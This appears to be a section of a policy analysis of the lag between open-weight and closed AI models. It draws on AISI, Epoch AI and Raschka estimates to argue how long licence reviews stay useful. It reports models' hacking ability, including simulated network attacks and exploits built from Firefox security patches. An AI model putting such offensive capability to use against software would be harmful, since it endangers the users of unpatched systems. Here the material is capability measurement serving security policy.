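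*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer, shorter estimate of the lag between open and closed models. For each major open model, it measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

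Estimates of the gap are longer for hacking. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the tasks as the best closed models from four months before. On a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models appeared to be catching up. In October, however, Epoch AI put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its own index of hacking ability. An earlier Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, found a gap of about 5.7 months on offensive tasks.

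| Estimate | Ability | Lag | Share used by a 60-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | About 4 months | 49% |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | 28% to 49% |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | 28% to 33% |
| Raschka, 4 November | General | 64 days | 94% |
| Raschka, 3 December | General | 93 days | 65% |

The last column assumes that open developers would advance at the same pace whether or not the closed model was on sale. If they learn partly by distilling that model, a review that delays its release also delays their progress. A review also takes up less of the lead if it happens while the developer is still running its own tests. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the technical lead may be longer than the public one.

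Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November that the lag might also grow to nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and American companies were making distillation harder. A 60-day review would then use up less than a quarter of the American lead. But this is a forecast, and it depends on chip rules that are very new.

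### Average ability and dangerous ability

An average can hide a large difference in the one ability a licence is meant to control. An open model that matches a four-month-old closed model overall might be nearly level with the newest closed models in mathematics and a year behind them in hacking, or the reverse. Developers choose which skills to train, and many want good scores on well-known public tests.

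Abilities also improve in jumps. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into an attack. In April, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability from that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its results for open models don't predict whether later open models will make similar jumps. Rivals may match Mythos Preview on the usual schedule if its jump came mainly from more computing power, but they could take much longer if it came from a training method that Anthropic has kept secret.

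A model can be dangerous well before it reaches the frontier. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. GLM-5.3 trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months. An attacker with a specific target only needs a model that can do the job, even if a better closed model exists.

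The measured gap may also overstate the delay for a determined attacker. AISI did no special work to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker who has the weights can further train the model on the task they care about.

These figures don't apply to biology, because AISI and the two other studies measured only hacking. A biological weapon also requires laboratory work that a model can't do for its user. @IT reports the argument that the practical obstacles to making biological or nuclear weapons are far higher than those to attacking software. Even if an open model closed the gap in biology, an attacker would therefore still face other barriers, whereas an attacker with working code can use it the same day.

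### What a licence can still do

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap, but the tests don't support a claim that strong. He made the argument on 26 June, the day Commerce restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5. Defenders still have some lead, but the case for restricting any particular model weakens quickly, and an access rule written for Mythos 5 could be pointless within a year.

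A licence requirement should therefore end when the evidence no longer supports it. An authority could test the strongest open model every three months on the dangerous tasks that justified the requirement, and lift the requirement once that model did as well as the restricted one. The AI Diffusion Rule used a cruder version of this comparison by excluding closed models weaker than the best open one. The comparison should measure the dangerous ability itself, because an open model with a high average score may still be far behind at hacking.

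Software repairs last longer than either kind of control on the model. If a hospital uses its head start to fix a flaw in its infusion pumps, no attacker can exploit that flaw, whichever model they use. The Firefox result shows that the repair also has to reach users quickly, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw.

An American licence is weakest against foreign open models. So far the voluntary review doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web. In late July the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models, @IT reports. Such a ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model, but it couldn't recall weights that had already been released.

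A licence to publish weights would have the same limit. On 3 December the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the government had refused to let Amazon publish Ergo on 1 December, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi, which was stronger. The refusal would mainly have affected users who wanted an American model.
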